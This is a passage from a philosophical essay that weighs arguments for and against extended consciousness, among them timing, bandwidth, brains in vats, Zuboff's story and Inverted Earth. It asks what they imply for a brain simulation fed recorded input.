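Clark considers the third argument the most promising. It starts from the fact that brain and body affect each other at the same time. In the picture that Hurley called input-output, they instead act in sequence: the senses deliver information, the brain processes it and selects a movement, and the cycle begins again. But the eyes move while the brain is still processing what they saw a moment ago, and each movement changes what it processes next. Cosmelli and Thompson add many examples from inside the body, such as the sense of balance, which relies partly on blood pressure and on the weight of the abdominal organs.

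A pair of equations makes the idea clearer. Let b stand for the state of the brain and e for the state of the body and its surroundings. Then

db/dt = F(b, e)  and  de/dt = G(b, e).

In the first equation, how the brain changes depends on its own state and on the state of everything else. In the second, how everything else changes depends on its own state and on the brain's. Nobody can solve either equation without the other. If the influence is strong in both directions, it is artificial to say that one part of the system produced an effect and the other merely helped.

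This isn't yet a reason to believe that experience extends beyond the brain, because the body might affect experience only through b. Noë therefore also claims that there is no such thing as a person's experience at an instant.

Clark grants that experience takes time and asks why. Perhaps some activity has to build up to a threshold, last for a while once it gets there, or change in a particular way. In each case the activity could be neural.

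Hurley and Noë can still say that some patterns of neural change cannot occur without the rest of the loop. In 2004, for example, Noë suggested that rolling a liquid across the tongue may be the only way, or the only biologically possible way, to produce the exact flavour of wine. The liquid, the tongue and the rolling would then belong to the physical basis of the experience. Clark compares them to a conductor without whom a large orchestra can't play in quite the same way. He sums up the argument as "Deep Dynamic Entanglement + Unique Temporal Signature = ECM", where ECM stands for the extended conscious mind.

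The second term is a weak point when the subject is a computer and not an animal. Suppose e*(t) is a recording of everything that reached the woman's brain during the sip. A replayed-input simulation solves only one equation, db/dt = F(b, e*(t)). Given the same starting state and chance events, b will go through the same changes as before, as in the toy system with two switches. So even if a tongue is the only biologically possible source of the pattern, it isn't the only possible source. Noë could answer that nobody could have made the recording without a tongue. That is probably true, but the tongue is then part of the recording's history and isn't present while the simulation runs.

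The replay does lose the first term, since b no longer influences e. An enactive philosopher could drop the claim about unique patterns and insist that two-way coupling matters in its own right, but would then need to explain why it should affect how the wine tastes.

### Causes and constituents

Block raised the best-known objection in his 2005 review of Noë's book. According to Thompson and Cosmelli, he argues that Noë confuses what causes an experience with what constitutes it. Having a body and knowing how to use it may well help cause a perceptual experience. But Block thinks the right brain activity would be enough for the experience however it came about, so he would count rolling the wine around the mouth as a cause of the taste, not part of it.

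Noë sometimes invited the charge, as when he wrote that the environment "can drive and so partially constitute" mental processes. That inference is the coupling-constitution fallacy that critics see in the argument about Otto. Clark himself illustrates the mistake with a television. The incoming signal controls the picture from moment to moment, but the transmitter isn't part of the television.

Thompson and Cosmelli think that Block misread Noë. They say enactive philosophers are offering a framework for explaining perception, not a metaphysical claim about what experience is made of. On their view, we should first describe perception correctly, as an interactive relationship with the world, and then look for the mechanisms of that relationship, which will naturally include the body. This defence helps only someone who already accepts the description. Block can agree that tasting wine is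 a relationship with wine and still ask whether the taste depends on the relationship itself or only on its effects in the brain.

There is some evidence on Block's side. Jesse Prinz points out that nobody has found cells outside the brain whose activity varies with experience in the right way and at the right times. People who lose the brain areas that represent a part of the body stop experiencing that part, whereas people who lose a limb may still feel pain in it. Thompson and Cosmelli answer that such studies compare one experience with another in people who are already awake and aware. The studies may show which neurons make the difference between seeing a face and seeing a house, but they do not show that those neurons would be enough for consciousness. This is a good reply to the question of whether a brain on its own could be conscious at all, but a weaker one to the question of why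 one wine tastes different from another, because the studies investigate that sort of difference.

Clark doesn't think either side can win by insisting on where to draw the line. He calls this "a deep stalemate" and looks for evidence that would break it.

### Slow bodies and fast brains

He finds it in the speed of neurons. His premises are that conscious experience may require different groups of neurons to coordinate their activity extremely precisely, that the rest of the body is too slow to join in, and that anything too slow to join in can influence an experience only as an external cause.

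The second premise comes from Chris Eliasmith, who points out that bodies have mass and so slow down the flow of information between the brain and the world. In engineering terms, the body is a low-pass filter, a medium that lets slow variations through and weakens fast ones. Walls do this to sound, which is why people in the next room hear the bass of a song but not much of the treble. The simplest such filter passes a fraction

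1/√(1 + (f/c)²)

of a signal's strength, where f is the signal's frequency and c is a cut-off that depends on the material. With a cut-off of 10 cycles per second, chosen here only for illustration, the filter would pass about 71 per cent of a signal at 10 cycles per second, 10 per cent at 100 and 1 per cent at 1,000. Events that have to match to within a thousandth of a second would barely get through.

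Clark takes his figure for the brain, a thousandth of a second, from a review by Wolf Singer, who wrote that neurons in the cortex can synchronise their responses "with millisecond precision over surprisingly large distances". Clark doesn't give corresponding figures for muscles or eye movements, so he leaves open the size of the gap between them and the brain. The role of synchrony is also in doubt. One theory is that it binds the features of a scene into a single experience, but Lamme and Spekreijse (1998) reported that synchrony does not represent the separation of textures, and Thiele and Stoner (2003) reported that it does not correlate with the coherence of motion. Clark cites both papers for the alternative suggestion that synchrony goes with attention, which in turn lets information into conscious experience. He acknowledges that his conclusion depends on some theory of this kind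 being correct.

The third premise is more questionable. Clark himself allows that slow gestures can be part of reasoning that also involves fast neural activity. Vold (2015), in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness*, makes a similar point with a mechanical watch, whose spring, gears and wheels move differently and at different times but belong to one mechanism. A part doesn't have to be as fast as its neighbours if it does its job at the right moment. Clark would say that experience is a special case because binding happens from moment to moment. But even if the tongue can't take part in binding, experience may consist of more than binding.

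Thompson and Cosmelli raise three objections. One is that the body does not act as a low-pass filter, because light passes through the lens of a moving eye and reaches the first stages of visual processing in a fraction of the time the brain needs to build up coordinated activity. This seems to confuse delay with filtering. A satellite telephone call arrives late but keeps its high frequencies, whereas a wall removes them with hardly any delay. The objection also covers only sensory input. Eliasmith was writing about output through muscles and limbs, and a loop that includes both can go no faster than its slower half.

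They also object that Clark treats an experience as an internal state from the start. If perceiving is an interaction with the world, rapid brain activity is a necessary part of that interaction but not the whole of it. This is a fair reply to anyone who offers the timing argument as a proof. But like Ward's argument, it depends on a conception of experience that Clark and Block do not share.

Their last objection is that Clark ignores what it takes for a creature to be conscious at all. Particular sights and tastes come and go quickly, but being awake is a background condition that changes slowly. The timing argument is about the taste of the wine, so it doesn't count against their claim that consciousness itself depends on a self-regulating body.

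### Speeds that a programmer can choose

Biology sets the speeds of an animal's neurons and muscles, but a programmer can choose both in a simulation. A computer might need an hour to calculate what the woman's neurons do in a millisecond. If the simulated body and world slow down by the same factor, Clark's argument is unaffected, because simulated muscles are still as slow relative to simulated neurons as real muscles are relative to real neurons.

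The programmer could also change the ratio, for instance by giving the simulated arm no mass or by letting the brain exchange signals with the simulated glass a thousand times faster than nerves allow. Clark restricts his conclusion to "standard human agents circa 2009" and accepts that a fast enough connection to a machine might one day enlarge the physical basis of a person's experience. This isn't a problem for functionalists, because a simulation with a changed ratio would no longer be faithful to the woman.

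A robot body is more troublesome, because it moves in real time. If the simulated brain ran a thousand times slower than hers, each of its millisecond operations would take a second, and a robot arm could keep up. Clark's reasoning would then give no grounds for excluding the arm from the machinery of experience. This set-up would be a poor copy of the dinner, since a three-second sip would be over after three milliseconds of simulated brain activity. Still, it shows that the timing argument excludes the body only where the body happens to be slower than the brain.

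If the argument does work for human beings, it supports the view that a simulation given replayed input would have the same experience. A recording that preserves the timing of the original signals would preserve everything that the taste consists of. The simulation would lack the loop through body and world, but that loop would be only a cause of the taste, not part of it.

### Bandwidth and direct availability

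Clark developed the timing argument from a brief suggestion Chalmers made in 2008. Chalmers explained the lack of convincing cases of extended consciousness by proposing that consciousness needs direct access to information at very high bandwidth (a very large amount per second), and that our connection to the environment carries too little.

Vold argues that this is false on any plausible reading. Computers already carry out more operations per second than brains do, so speed isn't peculiar to neurons. Nor is the connection between world and brain too slow, because people's experience keeps up with a changing scene in something close to real time. She adds that unconscious processes can be fast too. An experienced driver makes rapid adjustments without being aware of them. If high speed confines conscious processes to the brain, it might confine unconscious ones as well, and Clark and Chalmers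 would then be in trouble over the extended mind. (They can reply that Otto's belief about the museum isn't like driving. It just has to be there when he needs it.)

Chalmers conceded the main point, that perception does not have a lower bandwidth than the processes inside the brain. Light delivers an enormous amount of information to the eye, and this information is greatly reduced there and on the way to the brain.

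Instead of bandwidth, he proposed that consciousness requires information that is directly available for global control, which means that the systems guiding a person's reasoning and action can use it without an intermediary. Information about the glass has to travel to the woman's eye, then to her visual cortex, and then to the systems that control what she does. The neural activity behind her experience occurs partway through that last stage. Anything she has to perceive reaches those systems only indirectly, so on his proposal it cannot be part of her experience. Beliefs are different because they can be available in two steps, first to consciousness and then to control, and perception can supply the first step when Otto reads his notebook.

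Vold anticipated an appeal to directness and objected that eyes have no more direct access to the world than glasses do. Chalmers agrees that this may be true but says it is the wrong comparison. He is contrasting information in the environment with information already in the brain, and eyes and glasses both deal with information in the environment.

Vold also uses glasses to try to answer Chalmers, who had said that an argument for extended consciousness would need internally identical twins with different experiences. In Vold's example, Olga is wearing her glasses and sees clearly, while Twin Olga hasn't put hers on and sees a blur. But the glasses change the light that falls on Olga's retinas, and so soon change her brain. If the twins remained identical inside, there would be no reason to think that one saw more clearly. Vold's other example, a device worn on the ear that replaces damaged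 neurons, avoids this problem but resembles Diva's circuit. Chalmers grants that such a device could extend consciousness, because the person doesn't have to perceive it.

Chalmers says the argument from directness is not conclusive. Someone who believes in extended consciousness can deny that experience requires direct availability, or say that some extended processes meet that requirement. He offers directness as an explanation of why consciousness doesn't extend, for people who already doubt that it does because they lack good examples. It is a better explanation than bandwidth, and unlike the timing argument it doesn't depend on how fast anything runs. In a closed-loop simulation, information about the simulated glass would still be indirect if it reached the simulated brain through simulated eyes.

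What the proposal implies about a replayed-input simulation depends on what "control" means. Information from the recording is available to the systems that issue the simulated brain's commands, and it affects which commands they issue. If that counts as control, information is as available for control in the simulation as it was in the woman's brain. But the commands don't move anything, so a functionalist who requires actual effects on behaviour might say that the simulation controls nothing and that no information is available for control. Chalmers puts the boundary of experience inside perception and action, which suggests that he would accept the first reading.

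### Later defences

Later defenders of extended consciousness have tried to show that Clark's position is unstable. *Do Sensorimotor Dynamics Extend the Conscious Mind?* (Pepper, 2014) argues that nobody can consistently accept the extended mind and reject extended consciousness. *Sketch this* (2013) argues from the first to the second using an example from the extended mind literature, an artist with a sketchpad. Vold thinks that Clark and Chalmers's parity argument works as well for experience as for belief, unless they can find a relevant difference. Even if these arguments are right, they only link the two claims. A reader who was never convinced by the Otto example can reject both, and one who was convinced can use Chalmers's distinction between one step and two to separate them.

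Michael Kirchhoff and Julian Kiverstein make a more ambitious case based on predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors. In *Extended Consciousness and Predictive Processing*, they argue that the processes behind experience sometimes extend across brain, body and the social and material world. In *Is Perceptual Experience Controlled Hallucination?*, they explain that an agent's own movements help generate the flow of sensation, and that the agent can predict this flow only because it has a regular pattern. The pattern forms as agent and environment interact, so they regard it as belonging to both.

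Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2020), in *Attuning to the World*, add that the constituents of an experience need not all exist at the same time as the experience. Philosophers usually think of constitution as like clay constituting a statue, where both are present at once. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein think an experience is constituted over time, and in *Diachronic Constitution and Extended Consciousness* they give culture shock as an example. They hold that explaining such an experience means mentioning causes from well before it, and that these causes are sometimes part of what constitutes it. If so, nobody could cleanly separate a person from her culture and explain her experience by her brain alone.

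A traveller's upbringing shaped her expectations, but her brain may now contain them, and she may feel only their clash with an unfamiliar place. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein therefore need a reason to call her upbringing a constituent of the shock rather than an early cause of it, which is Block's objection again. Without such a reason, it is hard to say which parts of a person's past would not count as constituents too. Facchin and Negro have criticised the theory, and Kirchhoff and Kiverstein reply in *Commentary on "Predictive Processing and Extended Consciousness"* (2023) that none of the criticisms poses a problem for it.

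Hanna takes a more modest view in *Minding the Body*, holding that consciousness extends through the whole living body but not into the world around it. If he is right, a simulation of the dinner would need something like the woman's tongue, gut and bloodstream, but a program could simulate the wine.

Wheeler, who defends the extended mind, examines two arguments for extended consciousness, Ward's and one that relies on the experience of blind people with cameras, and finds neither decisive. But he doesn't think this makes the brainbound view correct by default. Following Hurley, he points out that many people believe nobody has any idea how physical processes could give rise to experience, yet are confident that if any do, they are in the brain. The first belief undermines the second, since someone who doesn't know how neurons produce the taste of wine can't rule out the tongue. To settle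 the matter, we would want to keep a brain exactly as it is, change everything around it, and see whether the experience changed.

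## What brains in vats and exact duplicates show

Philosophers have run this test many times as a thought experiment. They suppose that a brain stays exactly the same while its body and surroundings change, and ask whether its owner's experience would change too. If the experience stayed the same whatever replaced the body and the world, that would support the brainbound view. If it changed or stopped, experience would depend on something outside the brain, and not only through that thing's effects on the brain.

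In the standard brain-in-a-vat thought experiment, as Cosmelli and Thompson describe it, surgeons remove your brain, keep it alive in a vat of nutrients and wire its nerve endings to a supercomputer, which sends it exactly the impulses it would normally receive. Harman described such a case in 1973, and Putnam later made it famous. Philosophers have mostly used it to ask whether you could know that you are not in a vat, or what a brain in a vat could think about, but the question for brain simulation is what being in the vat would feel like.

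A second kind of case needs no surgery. By sheer chance, some particles come together and form an exact duplicate of a brain that is having an experience. (Swampman, a chance duplicate of a whole person, is a better-known relative, which philosophers use to ask whether experience depends on the past.)

### Opposite verdicts

Block thinks a brain formed by chance would have the experience that goes with its state. Thomas Metzinger, whom Thompson and Cosmelli quote, similarly says that with suitable stimulation, a brain in a vat could enjoy "exactly the same kind of conscious experience you do right now". He thinks that at every moment there is a smallest set of neural events whose properties are enough to determine what a person experiences.

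Noë disagrees. In a passage that Clark quotes, he infers from his view of experience as skilful probing that a duplicate of his brain at a single moment would not have any experience just by being a duplicate. Any experiences it later had would come from its interactions with its environment, and Noë sees little reason to expect them to be like his own unless that environment was also like his.

Part of this disagreement is only about duration, since a brainbound philosopher can grant that experience takes time. Clark therefore imagines a longer accident that produces a whole sequence of brain states. If chance reproduced the three seconds of brain activity the woman had while sipping her wine, Block would expect the taste of wine to occur. Noë's argument would still count against the taste occurring, since no animal explored anything during those three seconds.

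Neither verdict is evidence for the theory behind it. Metzinger expects the brain in the vat to have your experience because he already believes that neural events fix experience, and Noë expects the duplicate to have no experience because he already believes that experience is probing. Anyone without a theory can rely only on intuition, and intuitions about brains that form by chance are probably unreliable.

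### What the vat contributes

Clark agrees with Block that the machinery of experience is probably all in the head, but he doesn't think the brain in a vat helps to show this. He imagines scientists putting a brain in a vat after damage to area MT, a part of the brain involved in seeing motion. Without MT, the world looks like a series of still scenes. The scientists wire the vat deep into the brain so that it supplies whatever MT would have supplied, and the brain's owner sees motion again. Nobody would infer that MT does nothing when the rest of us see motion, because the vat is doing what MT normally does.

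The same goes for the body and the world. A computer could send a brain the signals that a hand, a tongue and some wine would have sent, and the brain's owner could taste wine. Even then, the hand, tongue and wine may be part of what the taste ordinarily consists of, because the computer may be doing what they usually do. Clark gives the extreme case of a single neuron in an enormously complex vat that does everything else. We wouldn't conclude that thought and experience consist only of what that one neuron does.

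He argues that the test is unfair if the vat leaves out some of what the world provides. But if the vat provides all of it, the test proves nothing, because what the vat provides may be essential to the experience. He also doesn't think it helps to point to dreams, or to the memories that surgeons can evoke by stimulating the brain. Some experiences may occur without help from an active body, but that doesn't show that all of them can, just as the fact that some experiences don't involve the auditory cortex doesn't show that none do.

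This seems right about the vat Clark has in mind, in which the scientists monitor the brain's outputs and adjust the simulated world to match. Such a vat has the same function as the simulated body and world in a closed-loop simulation. If the taste of wine survived in such a vat, we would learn that something else can replace the tongue, but not that the brain could have the experience without a tongue or a substitute.

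The dilemma is harder to apply to replayed input. A recording doesn't respond as the world does, so by Clark's reasoning it should be an unfair test. But leaving something out usually makes a test unfair by changing what happens in the brain, and here the brain's activity stays the same. Anyone who still calls the test unfair has to say that the world's responses matter to experience even when the brain would have been in the same states without them.

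A difference that the brain can't register could still matter to experience, though a brainbound philosopher may deny this. In the example of MT, suppose the scientists give the damaged brain a recording of the signals that a healthy MT would have sent on this occasion. Every other part of the brain then does what it would have done with a healthy MT. If activity in MT is part of what seeing motion consists of, something is missing from the experience, even though no other part of the brain can register the loss. So the rest of a system can carry on exactly as before when part of the basis of an experience is gone.

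### A brain spread over billions of baths

Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981) shows how far the reply could lead. In the story, a disease is destroying all of a young man's body except his nervous system. His scientist friends put his brain in a bath and stimulate it to produce the firing patterns of pleasant experiences. One night a watchman stumbles into the bath and splits the brain into its two hemispheres.

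The friends think of joining the hemispheres with wires, then by radio, but either way the signals between the halves would arrive slightly late and garble the pattern. So one of them suggests attaching a programmed "impulse cartridge" to each half to deliver the impulses the other half would have sent, at the moment they would have arrived. Since nothing now has to pass between the hemispheres, the friends can keep them in different laboratories, and some propose running one half of an experience on one day and the other half on another.

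At each stage a worried colleague called Cassander asks whether they have removed something essential: first the closeness of the two halves, then the causal connection between them, then their timing. The others always give much the same answer, that the neurons could not detect the change. Nothing in the parts of the brain that control speech or thought, they say, could register that an impulse came from a cartridge, and a mouth attached to the brain would report that their friend was having fun.

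Ten centuries later, billions of people are taking part, each looking after one neuron in its own bath with its own cartridge. One of them, Spoilar, has just replaced a worn neuron when a neighbour whose bath has broken asks to use his. Spoilar thinks that if one neuron can replace another of the same type, and position doesn't matter, then the same neuron can do the firing for both of them. By the same reasoning, one neuron of each type, fired once, would be enough for every possible pattern of firing and so, on the friends' theory, for every possible experience.

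Almost nobody would accept that conclusion, so one of the steps towards it must be wrong. Clark's lone neuron seems less absurd because his vat does the work of the missing brain and interacts with the neuron. In Zuboff's story, the cartridges deliver the right impulses, but the neurons no longer affect one another and nothing replaces that interaction.

The cartridges do inside the brain what a replayed-input simulation does at its edge. Functionalists who use narrow roles can still accept the replay and reject the cartridges. They can say that the organisation behind an experience consists partly of the effects that neurons have on each other. A cartridge between the hemispheres removes some of those effects, whereas a recording fed into the optic nerve leaves them all in place. (Whether it also matters what the neurons would have done in other circumstances is a further question for functionalists.)

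But this answer assumes that the organisation stops at the edge of the brain, which contradicts step 2 of the argument. A functionalist who uses wide roles can say that the effects of the woman's hand on the glass, and of the wine on her tongue, belong to the same organisation, and that a recording breaks up that organisation just as a cartridge does. Zuboff's story doesn't show which view is right, but it does show that neither side can settle the matter by asking how the neurons would know.

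### Building the vat

The cases so far depend on the assumption that someone could replace the body with something else without changing the brain. Thompson and Cosmelli examine this assumption by asking what engineers would have to build.

They begin with life support. The brain needs a protective container and a constantly recycled fluid to carry away waste. It also needs blood, or something like it, and the supply has to vary from place to place and from moment to moment, because blood flow in the brain is closely tied to neural activity. A pump and a recycling system have to keep oxygen, glucose, proteins and various ions within safe limits, which normally takes several organs outside the brain.

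The next difficulty is that the brain generates much of its own activity. Its needs at any instant depend on what it is doing, so no operator could set the supply from outside. The machinery has to respond to the brain, and the brain has to help regulate it. Thompson and Cosmelli say that only organisms, which maintain and regulate themselves, show the robustness and flexibility that this requires.

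Thompson and Cosmelli cite the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who thinks that this mutual regulation of brain and body also gives rise to a basic feeling of self. Damasio suspected that a brain in a vat might have "some mind" if it received realistic inputs at its nerve endings. But he said that anyone who supplied those inputs would have built a substitute body, and he doubted that they would match the inputs from a real one. Lawrence Shapiro found this confused. He saw no reason why the mind wouldn't be normal if the inputs were exactly right, and if nobody could get them exactly right, the thought experiment could not be set up. Thompson and Cosmelli defend Damasio by denying Shapiro's assumption that a brain with the same inputs would do the same things.

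Lastly, the engineers have to supply the right stimulation. For sight alone, a device must stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve as the scene would have, track the brain's commands to move the eyes, and adjust the signals as those movements would have changed them. It also has to avoid upsetting the life support, since every stimulus disturbs the brain's internal balance and something has to correct the disturbance at once. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that the brain itself must control the stimulation by moving and sensing, and that the best and probably only way to arrange this is to give it artificial sense organs and limbs.

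By now the vat keeps itself going and lets the brain act on the outside world. Thompson and Cosmelli call this vat a substitute body, made of different materials but organised in much the same way. They offer this as a null hypothesis that a defender of the brainbound view would have to refute.

The argument is most convincing about life support. The step from responsive stimulation to artificial limbs is less secure, because a computer model of an arm can respond to commands too. They rule that out because they accept a claim from Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that no computer could work out the responses fast enough. Even if a brain needs some kind of body to work, Block can still say that the body causes experience without being part of it.

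### Whether anyone could unplug a brain

Thompson and Cosmelli answer with a condition from Hurley's *Varieties of Externalism* (2010). Hurley calls cases like the brain in a vat "supervenience thought experiments". In these, we divide the factors that might explain an experience into those inside some boundary, such as the skull, and those outside it, then keep the inner ones constant and vary the outer ones. This works only if we can unplug the inner factors from one set of surroundings and plug them into another. If inner and outer factors always change together, we can't separate their contributions to the explanation.

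On Thompson and Cosmelli's account, the brain fails this condition. Removing the body changes the brain's activity, unless another body replaces it, and then the brain still has a body. They expect some philosophers to reply that the vat only has to be conceivable. Their answer is that we don't know what we are supposed to conceive of, because nobody knows which parts a conscious creature needs. The vat might need only neurons and their connections. Or it might also need glial cells, which researchers now think are critical for learning and memory, and the immune cells that work with them to influence mood and pain.

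Thompson and Cosmelli raise a similar problem for Block. He distinguishes the core of an experience's neural basis, which determines which experience it is, from everything else the brain contributes, which he counts as enabling conditions. They point out that a core normally works only as part of a larger system, which itself normally needs a body and an environment. They don't see how neurons produced by chance, without glia or blood vessels, could hold together long enough to have an experience.

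Block could suppose that chance also produced the brain's glia and a supply of fresh blood. Such a brain might well last for a three-second sip without a heart or kidneys. The engineering argument is much stronger against a brain that lives in a vat for years than against one that exists only for the length of an experience.

It is also compatible with supervenience, as Thompson and Cosmelli admit. In a clock, for example, the gears move the hour and minute hands together, so nobody can vary one while holding the other still. Yet the exact position of the hour hand is enough to determine the time on the dial. In the same way, the state of the brain might determine the experience even if nobody could separate the brain from the body.

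Thompson and Cosmelli are unconvinced by one argument on their own side. Hurley and Noë deny that experience supervenes on the brain, and they point to people who adapt to wearing coloured goggles. After these people adapt, different neural activity accompanies seeing the same white object. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that the activity before and after adaptation could share a more abstract neural feature, and that the experience might supervene on that feature.

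Their conclusion is therefore about explanation and doesn't contradict the claim about simulation that McLean formulated. They also say that a brain without a body would have no experience, but this relies on their view that consciousness is a way an organism regulates its life. The difficulty of building a vat doesn't establish that view.

### Ten seconds in the sand

Dennett's claim about speed comes from a story in which scientists try to convince a brain in a vat that it is lying on a beach. They can fairly easily supply music, warmth and the tingle of sand on the back. Letting the brain's owner wiggle a finger is harder, because how the sand should feel then depends on how the finger moves. The scientists can calculate the feeling as the movement happens, or they can prepare a response to every possible movement in advance. Dennett thinks even the fastest computer would be too slow for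 the calculation, and that there are too many responses to store.

Some small numbers show how bad the storage problem is. Suppose that the finger can make ten different movements, and that its owner chooses one of them three times a second for ten seconds. That makes 30 choices with ten options each, so the number of possible sequences is

10 × 10 × … × 10 = 10³⁰.

Storing the shared openings of these sequences only once would hardly help, because it would still leave about 1.1 × 10³⁰ separate pieces to store. Playing all the sequences one after another would take 10³¹ seconds, more than twenty trillion times the age of the universe. Both figures are for just one finger, with very crude choices.

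On any one occasion, however, the finger makes only one of these sequences. A recording of what the sand felt like that time has only 30 pieces, and it works perfectly as long as the brain issues the same 30 commands again. If the brain commands a push to the right where the recording has a push to the left, its owner will feel sand piling up on the wrong side. So a recording can replace the beach for a single run, but the scientists would need the whole library to replace it whatever the brain did.

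Real sand doesn't contain such a library either. It responds only to the movements the finger makes, which means 30 responses in ten seconds. Dennett therefore suggests using real things, as flight simulator builders do when they put the trainee in a real cockpit and tilt it with hydraulic lifters. The scientists would, in his phrase, use a real world "to store its own information".

Dennett's scientists have to hurry because a living brain keeps running while they calculate. If the brain is simulated too, a programmer can pause it after each command, take an hour to work out how the sand would feel, and then continue. Thirty slow calculations are enough, so speed is no reason to give the simulated brain a real finger or real sand. Preparing all the responses in advance is still as hopeless as before.

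### The same test on a computer

A simulated brain can also meet the condition that a living brain fails. Let s(t) stand for the complete state of the simulated brain at step t, and u(t) for the input it receives then. The program calculates the next state by a rule:

s(t+1) = F(s(t), u(t)).

In a deterministic program, F gives exactly one result for each state and input, so two runs that start in the same state and receive the same inputs will be in the same state at every step. A programmer could run the simulated brain in a closed loop with a simulated body and a simulated glass of wine, storing every input to the brain. The programmer could then run the brain again from the same starting state, using only the stored inputs. The two simulated brains would match in every detail at every step.

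Thompson and Cosmelli's reasons for denying that identical inputs guarantee identical states don't apply here. One was the brain's extreme sensitivity to its starting condition. Imagine that every difference between two brains doubles at each step. A difference of one part in a billion would then grow about a billionfold in 30 steps, but a difference of zero would still be zero. Their other reason was random noise. A program usually gets its random numbers from a formula, which yields the same numbers again if it starts from the same value, and a programmer can store numbers from any other source along with the inputs. (On some parallel computers, additions may happen in a varying order, which changes the last digits of the results, so the programmer has to fix the order as well.)

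Life support also becomes easier to provide. A simulation detailed enough to include blood flow needs values for oxygen and glucose, but in the second run these can come from the recording like everything else. The computer needs electricity, but its power supply doesn't have to respond to which simulated neurons are firing. So Hurley's condition holds in the simulated case, because the programmer has unplugged the simulated brain from one set of surroundings and plugged it into another without changing its states.

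This comparison is between two runs of a program. It doesn't show that a simulation can match the woman, since a scan of her brain would have limited precision and her neurons are noisy. It is also relevant to experience only if we suppose that the closed-loop run has experience. Many functionalists would grant this, and they would then have to decide whether the run on the recording has the same experience.

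Other parts of Thompson and Cosmelli's position survive. We can't explain why the second simulated brain received those signals in that order without mentioning the simulated tongue and wine in the first run, so body and world still belong in the explanation. The second brain also regulates nothing. When it sends a command to speed up the heart, the blood supply increases only because it increased in the first run. If consciousness is a process by which an organism regulates its own life, the second run lacks it, and perhaps the first does too, since a simulated body keeps nothing alive. But this conclusion now depends entirely on their view of consciousness, because they can no longer argue that nobody could keep the brain the same while taking the body away.

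A programmer could run this test, but nobody could observe the result, because the two simulated brains send the same commands to the lips and tongue at every step. If a simulated companion at the dinner asks what the wine is like, and the first brain issues commands that would produce the word "sour", the second brain hears the recorded question and issues the same commands. The same is true of anything else the brain might do to express its experience. Anyone who thinks the second brain would taste something different, or nothing, must therefore argue from what a taste is, for instance by claiming that the wine itself is part of it.

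## Whether experience depends on the objects perceived or on the past

A photograph of one identical twin can match a photograph of the other in every detail. The photographs still differ in who stood in front of the camera, which nobody could discover by examining the paper. Some philosophers think that matching brains can differ in a similar way, and that this kind of difference can change how things look and taste. They can agree with Clark and Block that everything that carries an experience is in the head, and still deny that an exact copy of it would have the same experience.

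### From content to feel

The case of Albert and his duplicate on Twin Earth persuaded many philosophers that what a belief is about can depend on the believer's surroundings. Fred Dretske, Michael Tye and William Lycan extended this conclusion to experience. They argued that what an experience represents determines how it feels, and that what a brain state represents depends on its connections with things outside the head. If so, how an experience feels also depends on those connections, a view called phenomenal externalism.

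Dretske, in *Experience as Representation*, defends the link between how an experience feels and what it represents by comparing an experience to a story. The story of Cinderella has a pumpkin in it, but the physical book does not. Similarly, a person can see something orange and round without anything in her brain being orange or round. When we say how seeing a pumpkin differs from seeing a lime, we mention the colours and shapes of the pumpkin and the lime, not of anyone's neurons. The comparison also covers hallucination. Someone who hallucinates a pink rat is in a state that represents something pink and rat-shaped when nothing nearby is pink or rat-shaped, just as a faulty radar can show an aircraft approaching from the east when the sky is empty.

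Critics look for experiences that represent the same thing but feel different. Block's example is that hearing something overhead feels different from seeing it there. Tye replied that hearing also represents loudness, so the two experiences don't represent exactly the same things. Dretske adds that each sense may also represent the channel through which its information arrives. He admits he doesn't know how plausible this is. It also makes the theory rather too easy to defend, since its defenders can answer any example by supposing that the experience represents something extra.

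The other half of the argument needs an account of how a brain state comes to represent anything. Dretske and Tye think it does so roughly as a thermometer does, by having the job of tracking some property. Pautz, in *The Real Trouble with Armchair Arguments against Phenomenal Externalism*, gives what he considers the best argument for this account, although he rejects it. When you see a tomato, something looks round to you. But why should a firing pattern be an experience of roundness in a brain that formed by chance in a vat and has never had any connection with round things? Depending on how someone wired that brain to a body, either round things or square things could produce the pattern. A tracking theorist can say that your own pattern is about roundness because its job is to occur when something round is there. Someone who thinks the firing alone is enough seems to have to accept its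 link with roundness as a basic fact.

In *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, Loar (2003) instead starts from how perceptions and thoughts seem to their owner. He thinks they seem to refer to things, and that they would seem the same way to a twin of his who was cut off from the world. What they actually refer to can depend on the surroundings while the feel stays the same. This preserves the brainbound view, but it doesn't explain why one firing pattern seems to present something round and another something square.

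Jesse Prinz thinks that science has already refuted phenomenal externalism, because every measurable change in experience comes with a measurable change in the nervous system. Pautz replies that this evidence favours neither side. When you look from a lemon to a blue cup, your neural state changes, but so does the colour it normally tracks. Since both change together, the correlation can't show which of them matters to the experience. To find out, we need a case in which only one changes.

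### Inverted Earth

In *Inverted Earth*, Block (1990) imagines a planet where everything has the complementary colour to its colour on Earth. The colour words are switched too, so people there call their yellow sky "blue". Scientists knock you out, put colour-inverting lenses in your eyes, change your body's pigments to match and take you there. When you wake up, the yellow sky looks blue to you and your neighbours call it "blue", so you don't notice any change.

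At first you are wrong about the sky's colour. If you stay for decades, your word "blue" gradually comes to mean what your neighbours mean by it, which is yellow, and Block argues that your experience of the sky comes to represent yellow too. Yet the sky never seems to change colour. If the content of your experience has changed while its feel has stayed the same, the feel can't depend on content alone.

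Bain (2007), in *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases*, sorts accounts of such cases by whether they say that the colour content of visual experience changes. A tracking theorist can say that it doesn't, because evolution gave your brain state the function of tracking blue, and living elsewhere for years doesn't change your evolutionary history. On this view, the sky still looks blue to you, and your experience still misrepresents its colour, even after the meanings of your colour words have changed.

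Other externalists tie content to a person's normal environment, and they can't say this. As Bartlett explains in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth*, their view implies that moving somewhere with a different-coloured sky must eventually change the colour content of your experience, and so its feel. They then have to explain why you wouldn't notice. They can say that your memories also depend on your surroundings, so the colour you remember changes along with the colour you see. This is consistent but hard to believe, because the sky would go from looking blue to looking yellow without your being able to tell.

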